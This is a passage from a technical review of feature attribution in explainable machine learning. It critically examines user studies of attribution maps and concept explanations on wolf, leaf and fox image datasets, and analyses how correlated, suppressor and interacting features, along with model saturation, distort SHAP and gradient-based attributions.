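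Colin and colleagues offer the idea only as a hypothesis, proposed to explain results they already had. The fox results provide a small further check. If the network tells foxes apart by fine details, the coarse methods, Grad-CAM and Occlusion, should do worst, and they did have the two lowest scores. But the differences were not significant, and two given methods out of six would take the last two places by chance one time in 15. More importantly, Saliency did not help either. A mismatch in resolution may affect which method is best, but it doesn't explain why the finer methods also failed.

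Blurring the maps of a single method by different amounts would separate the effect of complexity from the effect of resolution. If simplicity matters, people should do better with blurred maps on both the wolves and the leaves. If the map's resolution has to match the size of the feature, blurring should help on the wolves and hurt on the leaves.

### Location without content

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that attribution maps show where the important features are but not what about them matters. A map may highlight a fox's ear without showing whether the network responds to a pointed or round ear, or to a narrow or broad base. People can sometimes work this out by comparing highlighted regions across images. Snow and grass look so different that anyone who looks at the background will notice the rule, but people may not find the rule by comparing two similar ears.

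*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a network trained on ImageNet in which several filters respond to the same buttons in a photograph. Filters for round buttons count in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a filter for keyboard layouts does the reverse. A heatmap that adds up all the filters can show that the buttons mattered, but not which of their properties did.

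A simple model shows why a map might help in one case and not in another. Let $p$ be the chance that a person finds the right part of the image, and $q$ the chance that they then recognise the difference between the classes. If people who miss either step guess between two answers, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,q$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a map raises $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7. If the difference is obvious, with $q = 0.95$, accuracy rises from 64% to 83%. If it is subtle, with $q = 0.1$, the same map raises accuracy from 51.5% to 53.5%, which an experiment with 30 people per group would almost certainly miss. A map can therefore direct attention equally well on two datasets but help much on only one.

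### Do the highlighted patches look alike?

To test their explanation, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method rated most important and measured how similar the patches from the two classes looked. They used LPIPS, which compares images using a neural network's internal features and approximates human judgements of similarity well. LPIPS measures distance, so they reported 1 − LPIPS, where a higher score means greater similarity.

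| Method | Husky vs. wolf | Leaves | Kit fox vs. red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |

The similarity scores range from 0.241 to 0.309 on the wolves, from 0.277 to 0.440 on the leaves and from 0.378 to 0.410 on the foxes. Average similarity rises from wolves to leaves to foxes, while average utility falls. Across all 18 combinations of method and dataset, the correlation between similarity and utility, calculated from the published scores, is −0.75. Similarity predicts utility much better here than faithfulness does. But as with faithfulness, the 18 points provide little more evidence than three would, one for each dataset.

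Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity. A fixed threshold doesn't fit the Integrated Gradients result on the leaves. Those maps had a similarity of 0.411, higher than any score on the foxes, yet they helped people significantly, with a utility of 1.11. A threshold low enough to rule out the fox maps would also rule out these.

Within individual datasets, the relation is convincing only for the wolves, where the correlation is −0.97. On the leaves the correlation is −0.62, but it is about zero without Gradient × Input, which had both the highest similarity and the lowest utility.

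A larger problem is that the attribution methods being judged also choose the patches. On the wolf images, a method that correctly highlights the background produces patches of snow for one class and grass for the other, which look different, while a method that wrongly highlights the animal produces patches of similar fur. The similarity score can therefore be high because the method missed the feature, even though the feature is easy to see. This could explain much of the strong correlation on the wolf images without the distinction between where and what.

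The same could be true of the foxes. The network may use subtle differences between ears, as the hypothesis requires, or it may use something obvious, such as the setting, while all six methods highlight fur. The second case would be a failure of faithfulness, but the similarity test can't tell the two apart. The test also has no baseline for how similar random patches from each dataset look, so some of the difference between datasets may come from the photographs in general.

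A planted feature would remove the first problem, because the experimenters could cut out the right patches themselves. They could then ask people to sort the patches by the classifier's output. If people can't sort them even after studying labelled examples, highlighting the same patches in whole images is unlikely to help.

### Adding concepts

If people fail because they don't know what matters in a highlighted region, an explanation that identifies it should help. *CRAFT* tests this with a method of the same name, which finds recurring visual patterns, called concepts, in the images that a network assigns to a class. The method illustrates each concept with sample crops and marks where it appears in a particular image.

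The method splits a network into an early part $g$, which turns an image into a list of activations, and a later part $h$, which turns the activations into an output. It cuts many crops from images of the class, passes them through $g$ and stacks the activations in a matrix $A$. It then looks for two matrices without negative entries whose product is close to $A$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

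Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. Because $U$ and $W$ have no negative entries, concepts can only add to one another, so a crop might consist of a lot of "fur" and a little "ear". People have to infer these names from the crops in which each concept is strongest.

To find out which concepts matter to the network, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in $U$ by random numbers between 0 and 1 and observes the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

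$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big(\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the output's variation that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ varies. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT can use an earlier layer to split it into smaller ones. Finally, it uses Grad-CAM to produce a heatmap for each concept.

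*CRAFT* illustrates the benefit with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap highlights parts of the picture but doesn't make the error any clearer. The two most influential concepts seem to be dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when shovelling snow.

### Concepts helped on the wolves and not on the foxes

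The user study in *CRAFT* follows the procedure of Colin and colleagues on the same three datasets. One group of participants saw CRAFT's concepts with their heatmaps, a second saw only the concepts, and a third saw concepts from ACE, an earlier method that cuts images into segments and groups segments with similar activations. The table compares the utility of each type of explanation with the best score for an attribution method.

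| Explanation | Husky vs. wolf | Leaves | Kit fox vs. red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the wolves, people given the full CRAFT explanation correctly predicted the classifier's output 94.5% of the time over the three sessions, compared with 82.5% for Grad-CAM. On the leaves, CRAFT scored highest, but its lead of 0.02 over Saliency and SmoothGrad is too small to be meaningful with groups of about 30 people.

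Concepts did not help on the foxes, the most important test of the hypothesis. People with the full explanation were right 52.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 59.9% for people with no explanation. The ACE group scored 47.0%. Concepts helped most on the wolves, where location alone was already enough for most people to learn the rule.

*CRAFT* reused the earlier experiment's scores for the no-explanation condition and the attribution maps, and recruited new participants only for the concept conditions. Participants were not randomly assigned to see concepts or no explanation, so differences between the two pools could have affected the comparison. The concept groups were also small, with 22 to 32 people each. These limitations matter most for the apparent harm on the foxes and are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

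One can defend the hypothesis by arguing that CRAFT didn't give people the missing information. It illustrates a concept with crops, and crops of kit fox ears next to crops of red fox ears may puzzle people as much as a heatmap over the ears. *CRAFT* acknowledges that some concepts are hard to define. In a separate test, people saw five crops from one class and had to pick the one that belonged to a different concept. Lay people succeeded 61% of the time and machine-learning experts 70%, far above the 20% expected from guessing, but many concepts were evidently unclear.

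This defence is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If every failure of a concept-based method means that the method did not convey the "what", no result could count against the hypothesis. Testing it would require an independent check that people understood the concepts before they tried to predict the classifier's output.

### Explaining one class when the choice is between two

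CRAFT may have failed on the foxes for a more specific reason. Its importance scores show which concepts matter for one class, whereas participants had to choose between two. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, argue that for easily confused classes the natural question is why the network chose one class rather than the other. They start from the same kind of concepts as CRAFT but explain the margin between the scores $z_a$ and $z_b$ of the two classes:

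$$M_{a,b}(x) = z_a(x) - z_b(x)$$

They then apply Integrated Gradients to this margin, with the concepts as features. A positive attribution means that the concept favours class $a$ over class $b$, and a negative one means the reverse.

The change can reverse the order of importance, as this invented example for a beagle and an English foxhound shows.

| Concept | Effect on beagle score | Effect on foxhound score | Effect on margin |
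|---|---|---|---|
| Hound-like face | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Ear shape | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

An explanation of the beagle score ranks the face highest, so someone who learns from it to look for a hound-like face will call both dogs beagles. An explanation of the margin ranks the ears highest instead.

Visser and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-50 that often confuses beagles and foxhounds. Several important beagle concepts also raised the foxhound score, so their effects partly cancelled. One concept taken from beagle images favoured the foxhound overall. For beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses less, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the concepts with the largest contrastive scores changed the margin between the two classes more than removing random ones. Contrastive scores had the clearest advantage over ordinary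 importance scores for concepts that favour the other class. The study did not test whether any of this helps people.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes the same difficulty with Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. The husky concepts include noses, eyes, fur and pointed ears, and the malamute concepts look too similar to these to explain the network's choice. Contrasting the classes revealed two other concepts, grass and the tops of human heads. When the experimenters inserted a person into sixty images, the network's average score for "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265. When they inserted a blank patch instead, it fell only to 0.342. So the classes differed partly in something easy to see, which explanations of either class alone had not shown.

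The attribution maps for the foxes had the same limitation, because Colin and colleagues computed them from the score of a single class. Such a map may highlight whatever makes an animal look like a fox, regardless of which kind. For methods that keep the sign, such as Integrated Gradients, subtracting one class's map from the other's gives a contrastive map. If contrastive maps helped people on the foxes, then the original maps lacked a comparison between classes, and showing location might be enough after all.

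### Later user studies

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the experiment with 465 people, using otters and beavers instead of leaves and including a new no-explanation condition. Their method, also called VisionLogic, selects the few internal features that suffice to reproduce a prediction. For each feature, it looks for an image region that switches the feature off when blurred. Participants saw these regions as boxes.

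| | Husky vs. wolf | Otter vs. beaver | Kit fox vs. red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Utility of control map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Utility of ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Utility of CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Utility of VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

Again, nothing helped on the foxes. The most surprising result is CRAFT's utility on the wolves, which was 0.89 instead of 1.53. Geng and colleagues showed the CRAFT concepts as boxes to match the format of the other methods. Boxes show where a concept is but convey little about what it is, so the format may have removed the part of CRAFT that had helped people before. By the same reasoning, VisionLogic succeeded on the wolves mainly because it gave better information about location.

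The fox experiment is a weaker test than the original. People without explanations were right 84.1% of the time after five images, compared with 58.8% in Colin and colleagues' experiment, so the images or the network's errors must have been much easier to predict. Their average accuracy was 85.7%, so even perfect predictions by people with explanations would have given a utility of only 1.17.

Concept-based explanations have helped people detect when a known artifact affected a prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* describes a study of two classifiers, one of which relied on a black border around the image. Participants knew about the border and judged from an explanation whether it had affected the prediction. Concept Relevance Propagation shows the location of each concept together with example images. People who used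 it recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered and 72.6% of those in which it did not. With Grad-CAM the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, and with Integrated Gradients people did no better than guessing.

People also rated the concept explanations as the least clear of the five kinds, while Integrated Gradients was among the clearest and gave them the most confidence. An explanation that feels complicated can still be the most useful, which is evidence against a simple version of the complexity hypothesis. But a border is a conspicuous cue, more like the snow behind the wolves than the difference between two foxes.

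Concept explanations also helped people infer a text classifier's outputs more accurately for beer reviews and news articles in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025). However, the explanations may simply have given away the outputs, because they stayed visible while people answered.

Other studies test whether people recognise concepts, rather than whether they can use them to predict a model's behaviour. The 58 participants in *ConEx* (2026) matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described it in a word or two. A person could do both tasks well for "ear" without knowing which ears the network associates with which fox.

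Prototypes explain a prediction through typical examples of image parts. Two studies suggest that people using them still have difficulty with similar classes and wrong predictions. With the prototypes in *EPIC* (2025), people were confident about the network's correct predictions on ImageNet and on bird species but had trouble identifying the wrong ones. In *ProDG* (2026), people chose which of two explanations matched an image and were less accurate on bird species. *ProDG* attributes this to how similar the species look.

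## Correlated, interacting and noisy features

People usually know what each column of a table means, but an attribution can still mislead them. If two columns carry the same information, a model can use either one without changing its predictions. A model may also rely on a column that is unrelated to the label. In both cases, an attribution can describe the model accurately and still give people a wrong idea of the data.

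### Two columns with the same information

Suppose that $b = a$ in every row of a dataset, perhaps because two departments recorded the same measurement. The models $2a$, $a + b$ and $2b$ then make identical predictions on every row. With $(0, 0)$ as the reference input, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion all give these attributions at $(1, 1)$:

| Model | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ | Output if someone enters $b$ as 0 by mistake |
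|---|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $a + b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2b$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each pair of attributions is true of its model, and the last column shows why the difference can matter. But every row would look the same whether the label depended on $a$, on $b$ or on both, so the data support only the total of 2, not how it is split. If a researcher trained the first model and concluded that $a$ matters and $b$ doesn't, the conclusion would rest on how that model happened to train, not on the data.

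Observational SHAP, which fills in unknown features with values that tend to accompany the known ones, gives each column 1 for all three models if both columns average zero. Whichever column comes first reveals the other's value, so it gets the full 2 and the second gets 0. Averaging over both orders gives each column 1. This is a fair summary of the data but a false description of the model $2a$, which ignores $b$.

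Columns in real datasets are rarely exact copies of each other. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At $(1, 1)$, observational SHAP attributes 1.1 to $a$ and 0.9 to $b$ for the model $2a$, and the two values are swapped for the model $2b$. The attributions for the two models are nearly the same, but they rank the features in opposite orders.

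### A column that cancels noise

Suppose instead that the aim is to predict $z$ from $a = z + d$ and $b = d$, where $d$ is noise unrelated to $z$. In a brain-imaging study, $a$ might come from a sensor that picks up both brain activity and eye movements, and $b$ from one that picks up only eye movements. The model $a - b$ removes the noise and predicts $z$ perfectly. It needs $b$, even though $b$ alone carries no information about $z$. A feature like $b$ is called a suppressor variable.

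Let $z$ and $d$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, respectively. The table shows two people with $z = 1$ but opposite noise.

| Input $(a, b)$ | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, 2)$ | 3 and −2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| $(-1, -2)$ | −1 and 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

The interventional attributions are exactly what $a$ and $b$ contribute to the output, but they are easy to misread. The second person's attributions make $b$ look like evidence for a high $z$ and $a$ like evidence against it, although in the data $a$ is positively associated with $z$ and $b$ is unrelated to it.

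Observational SHAP doesn't give $b$ a score of zero either, because $b$ shows how much of $a$ is noise. For the second person, $b$ gets more credit than $a$. Whether that is true to the data depends on whether $b$ is judged alone or together with $a$. On its own, $b$ explains none of the variance of $z$, but adding it to $a$ raises the share explained from 20% to 100%.

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues used an example of this kind to warn brain researchers against reading a linear model's weights as a map of where a signal comes from. In 2023, Wilming, Haufe and colleagues mathematically analyzed a range of popular attribution methods on a two-feature classification problem with correlated noise, and found that most of them gave the suppressor a nonzero score. The researchers regard this as a serious limit on what people can conclude from such scores, since a reader may mistake the suppressor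 for a sign of the disease or brain process under study.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, the weights are 1 and −1, and the calculation gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The results are each feature's covariance with the model's output, so $b$ gets zero. They show the brain researcher where the signal appears. But an engineer who needs to know what happens if the second sensor fails would draw the wrong conclusion from that zero, because the model would fail too.

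### Interactions and noisy labels

Interactions make it harder to defend the rule that a feature unrelated to the label on its own should get no credit. With XOR, the label is 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1. If the features are independent coin flips, neither one alone helps to predict the label, but together they determine it. The rule would give both features zero credit. A looser rule could credit features that help in combination with others, but it would also credit the suppressor.

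XOR also shows that one score per feature can leave out important information. The output is 0 at both $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. With $(0, 0)$ as the reference, SHAP gives both features a score of 0 at $(1, 1)$, even though changing either one alone would flip the output. This is because SHAP averages over the order in which the features change from 0 to 1, and each feature raises the output by 1 when it changes first and lowers it by 1 when it changes second.

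In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) compared six attribution methods on simulated data with two features. The label was either the XOR of both features or the NOT of the first, in which case the second was unnecessary. They set the correlation between the features to 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1 and flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels, which gave 24 datasets of 1,000 rows each. They trained a decision tree and a random forest on each dataset.

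LIME and another local surrogate method gave both features similar scores on the XOR and NOT data. These scores look accurate on XOR, where equal scores are right, but overrate the unnecessary feature on NOT. Tree Interpreter, which follows a prediction through the splits of a tree, gave the scores most sensitive to label noise. Three versions of SHAP gave very similar results.

However, the experiment's reference answers are questionable. On the NOT data, Ayad and colleagues say that the second feature's score should equal its correlation with the first. When the correlation is 1, this rule requires equal scores even for a tree that uses only the first feature, so a method that correctly reports 1 and 0 is counted as wrong. They also treat both features as necessary for XOR at every correlation, but when the correlation is exactly 1, each feature determines the other, so either one is enough.

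Ayad and colleagues' treatment of noise has a similar problem. Flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random shrinks the relation between features and label to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its original strength, which is half at 25% noise and zero at 50%. They instead multiply the correct scores by $\varepsilon$, which makes features count for more at 50% noise than at 25%. Rescaling the scores to add up to 1, as they do for some of their comparisons, removes this factor but still leaves a definite "correct" answer at 50% noise, where the labels are pure chance.

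The trees' built-in importances give clearer evidence because they show what the models learned. These are the results for some of the NOT datasets, with the necessary feature first.

| Flipped labels | Correlation | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| 0% | 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.77, 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 |

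With perfectly correlated features and clean labels, both models were 100% accurate, but the tree used one feature and the forest used both equally. Ordinary training thus reproduced the duplicate example. Flipping a quarter of the labels hardly changed which feature the tree relied on. With half of them flipped, there was nothing to learn, and in one case the tree relied entirely on the unnecessary feature. An attribution that credits that feature describes the tree correctly, but the tree misrepresents the data.

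### Do attributions get worse as correlation rises?

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) varied correlation more finely. Their library, XAI-Bench, generates normally distributed features in which every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, then computes the label from them with a linear or nonlinear rule. Because the distribution is known, the library can calculate exactly how the features depend on one another, which researchers can only estimate for real data.

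The main comparison used a small neural network. For each feature, Liu and colleagues measured how much the output changes on average when that feature is redrawn from the values that fit the others:

$$\Delta_i = \big|\mathbb{E}\big(f(X) \mid X_{-i} = x_{-i}\big) - f(x)\big|$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for all the features except $i$. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these changes and the attributions. On linear data with $\rho = 0$, most methods scored above 0.9. As $\rho$ rose, the scores generally fell, and LIME lost up to about 90% of its score at $\rho = 0.99$. MAPLE, which combines ideas from local and example-based explanation, stayed fairly stable on two of the nonlinear datasets. The scores also fell with rising correlation for linear regression and decision trees.

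Liu and colleagues conclude that the methods become less faithful, but the metric would fall even for a perfect description of the model. In the duplicate example, redrawing $a$ to fit $b = 1$ always returns $a = 1$, so the output of the model $2a$ doesn't change and $a$ appears not to matter. With a correlation of 0.99, the change in output depends on the small amount by which $a$ differs from the value $b$ predicts, while the attribution depends on the whole value of $a$. So we can't tell from the results how much of the decline comes from the attributions and how much from the metric. XAI-Bench can also redraw a feature independently of the others, and repeating the comparison that way would help separate the two.

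The ranking of the methods also depends on the metric. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations. The table compares it with ordinary SHAP and random scores. Higher values are better throughout. The wine data imitate the correlations in a real dataset of 11 chemical measurements.

| Data and metric | Random | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear data, $\rho = 0.5$: faithfulness | 0.002 | 0.651 | 0.799 |
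| Nonlinear data, $\rho = 0.5$: match with exact Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.810 | 0.930 |
| Wine: faithfulness | −0.007 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| Wine: match with exact Shapley values | 0.004 | 0.825 | 0.945 |
| Wine: remove and retrain | 0.698 | 0.780 | 0.549 |

SHAPR matches the exact Shapley values best, but the comparison favours it because those values account for correlations and SHAPR was designed to estimate them. When features were removed and the model was retrained, SHAPR did worse than random scores. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can mislead when features are highly correlated, so this result doesn't show that SHAPR is useless.

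Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, asked whether SHAP and LIME attributions accurately describe the data. They reviewed 181 business-research papers that used one or both methods and found that 42.5% treated the attributions as evidence about the data. The share was 16.1% in the leading journals.

They then simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each, with three levels each of correlation, nonlinearity, interactions and number of features. For each dataset they chose the most accurate model from several families. Their direction score measures whether a feature's attribution rises and falls with the true outcome when only that feature changes. Their strength score is the rank correlation between the features' average importance in the trained model and their average importance in the true rule that generated the outcome.

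The attributions were often accurate on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. Wang and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for learning about the data from attributions. Correlation was the main cause of the errors, as one would expect from the duplicate example, in which the trained model may be $2b$ even though the true rule is $2a$. The other kinds of complexity had little practical effect.

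The strength score applies the same attribution method to the trained model and to the true rule, so it mainly measures how closely the model has recovered that rule. Errors the method makes in both cases can cancel out. The experiment also computes the outcome from the features, so it doesn't cover cases like the brain-imaging example, where the signal comes first and the sensors record it.

Wang and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and comparing their attributions, which doesn't require knowing the true rule. In their simulations, attributions that agreed across models tended to be correct, especially for strength. Agreement in the predictions was less informative. The check would reveal the problem with duplicates if training produced both $2a$ and $2b$, but it wouldn't reveal a suppressor, since $a - b$ is the only linear model that predicts $z$ perfectly and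 every good linear model will agree on it.

### Is a reliable ranking impossible?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, claim that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. They consider the importance of a feature over a whole dataset, such as its average absolute SHAP value, and write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. Their definitions are:

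- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one of every two features above the other.

The proof assumes that, for two correlated features $a$ and $b$, there is one model in which $a$ is more important and another in which $b$ is, such as the models $2a$ and $2b$. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say $a$. If the ranking is also stable, it puts $a$ first for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model has to put $b$ first, which is a contradiction.

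The argument is valid, but it assumes nearly all of its conclusion, since a single ranking can't describe two models that rank the features differently. Nobody who explains one particular model needs a ranking that is the same for every model, and a method that gave $2a$ and $2b$ the same ranking would be wrong about at least one of them. This step also doesn't depend on correlation, because two models can rank uncorrelated features differently too.

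Caraker and colleagues give a separate argument for why correlated features lead to such disagreements. Suppose two features are interchangeable, so that swapping them leaves the joint distribution of features and label unchanged. Swapping them inside a model then gives another model with the same average error but with the two features' importances exchanged. If training depends on chance and has no built-in preference for either feature, each feature should rank above the other in half of training runs.

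Being interchangeable is a much stronger condition than being correlated, as the preprint's own experiments show. Across 50 gradient-boosted models of breast cancer data, two measurements of cell nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In data from the lender Lending Club, none of the three pairs with correlations between 0.50 and 0.86 was unstable. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that instability requires similar importance as well as correlation, so their statement that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is too broad.

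Randomness in training is also necessary for rankings to differ between runs. With random sampling of rows and columns switched off, 50 training runs with different seeds gave identical rankings. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, always gives exact duplicate features the same weight.

The preprint also reports that a computer program checked 305 of its theorems and lemmas. This is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for real models. One set of assumptions implies that in gradient boosting the favoured feature of a correlated group is $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times as important as the others. For $\rho = 0.9$ this gives 5.3, but in measurements the models used the favoured feature 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others, depending on tree depth.

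### The survey of 77 datasets

To estimate how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

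The survey counts a dataset as unstable even if the only pair of features that changes places is at the bottom of the ranking, where the order hardly matters. It therefore doesn't show that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, which is how the introduction to the preprint describes the result.

A single pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, so datasets with many features also have many more chances to be counted that way. Suppose only 5% of all possible models would disagree with the majority on some pair. In a sample of 20 models, there is about a 7.5% chance that at least three will disagree, which would exceed the threshold. With 50 such pairs, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 98% if the pairs are independent. This could explain much of the difference between small and large datasets.

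Caraker and colleagues call 68% a lower bound because a test with 20 models can miss unstable pairs. They give the chance of detecting one as 60% in one place and 32% in another. But false alarms raise the figure, so it could be too high or too low. The survey also has no comparison with uncorrelated pairs, so it doesn't establish that correlation causes the instability. It does show that at least some rankings often change when people retrain a model, which is reason enough not to treat the order of two similar features in one model as a discovery.

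### What each remedy gives up

Chen and colleagues argued that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. They favoured interventional values, which are true to the model, for explaining a refused loan, and observational values, which are true to the data, for finding the genes behind a drug response. Liu and colleagues repeat this advice. It is sound for the loan, but "true to the data" can mean several things. Observational SHAP reflects which features are correlated, whereas Wang and colleagues test whether attributions recover the rule that generated the outcome. No method can recover that rule when features are exact duplicates, because the data don't show which duplicate the rule uses. Wang and colleagues recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses about the data and testing those hypotheses by other means.

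The following table applies the main remedies to the earlier examples, with the attributions of $a$ and $b$ in that order.

| Method | $2a$ at $(1, 1)$ | $2b$ at $(1, 1)$ | $a - b$ at $(3, 2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, −2 |
| Observational SHAP | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| One score for both features | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average over equally good models | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, −2 |

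Observational SHAP gives the same result for models that make the same predictions on the data. But it credits features that the model ignores, as in Chen and colleagues' example of body mass index. It also requires an estimate of how every set of features depends on the others, which is difficult with many features and few rows.

Caraker and colleagues say that switching to this version doesn't escape their impossibility result when two features have equal effects. The scores of 1.1 and 0.9 above show that this is right for rankings of near-duplicates, but a ranking doesn't show how far the disagreement has shrunk. With exact duplicates, the disagreement disappears. Caraker and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter because they used the "interventional" setting of a SHAP software package, which the researchers concede is not an exact implementation of conditional SHAP. Two of the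 experiments also report conflicting results. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the order flips 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

Giving correlated features one joint score avoids dividing the credit between them. For duplicates, the joint score of 2 is true of both the model and the data. But an applicant can no longer see from the score which entry to correct, and someone has to decide which features to group. In the suppressor example, $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.89, so a rule based on correlation would group them and hide that one of them only cancels noise.

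Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, offer a group score called BlockCIR. For a single feature, it measures how consistently the feature and the model's output are above or below their typical values together:

$$\text{CIR}_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sum_i \tilde{x}_{ij}\,\tilde{y}_i}{\sum_i |\tilde{x}_{ij}\,\tilde{y}_i|}\right)$$

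Here $\tilde{x}_{ij}$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ are the feature and the output in row $i$ after subtracting a typical value. A score of 1 means they always move together, and 0.5 means they have no consistent relation. The group version sums the terms of all features in the group. The calculation is fast because it never reruns the model, but for the same reason it can't identify which features the model uses. With exact duplicates, both features score 1 for the model $2a$, and the suppressor in $a - b$ scores about 0.5 even though the model depends on it.

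The remedy that Caraker and colleagues favour is to train many models and average the importances. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which similar features changed places from 18.7% to 3.7%. The number of models needed to get the order of two features right 95% of the time is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between their importances and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For the two measurements of cell nuclei, this comes to about 120 models. The preprint reports that 50 were enough to eliminate changes entirely, but it had trained only 50, so there may have been only one possible average to test. If two features are truly tied, no number of models settles the order, and the user has to report a tie.

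Averaging attributions across models shows what models of this kind tend to learn from the data, which may differ from what the model in use has learned. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. Averaging gave every applicant a stable reason, though kinds of income tied in 12.3% of cases. But a lender uses one model to refuse an applicant, and the main reason found by averaging can be a factor that this model hardly used. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs that model's attributions and a warning that the main reason might change if the model were retrained.

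## When a model breaks the assumptions of an attribution method

Every attribution method suits some models better than others. A gradient describes a linear model completely, but it can miss important features in a model whose output levels off. A dataset can therefore affect the quality of attributions through the model trained on it, even if the dataset's features are independent.

### Saturation

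The function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so Saliency and Gradient × Input both return 0, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 without the feature. Integrated Gradients with 0 as the reference input gives

$$(2 - 0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$$

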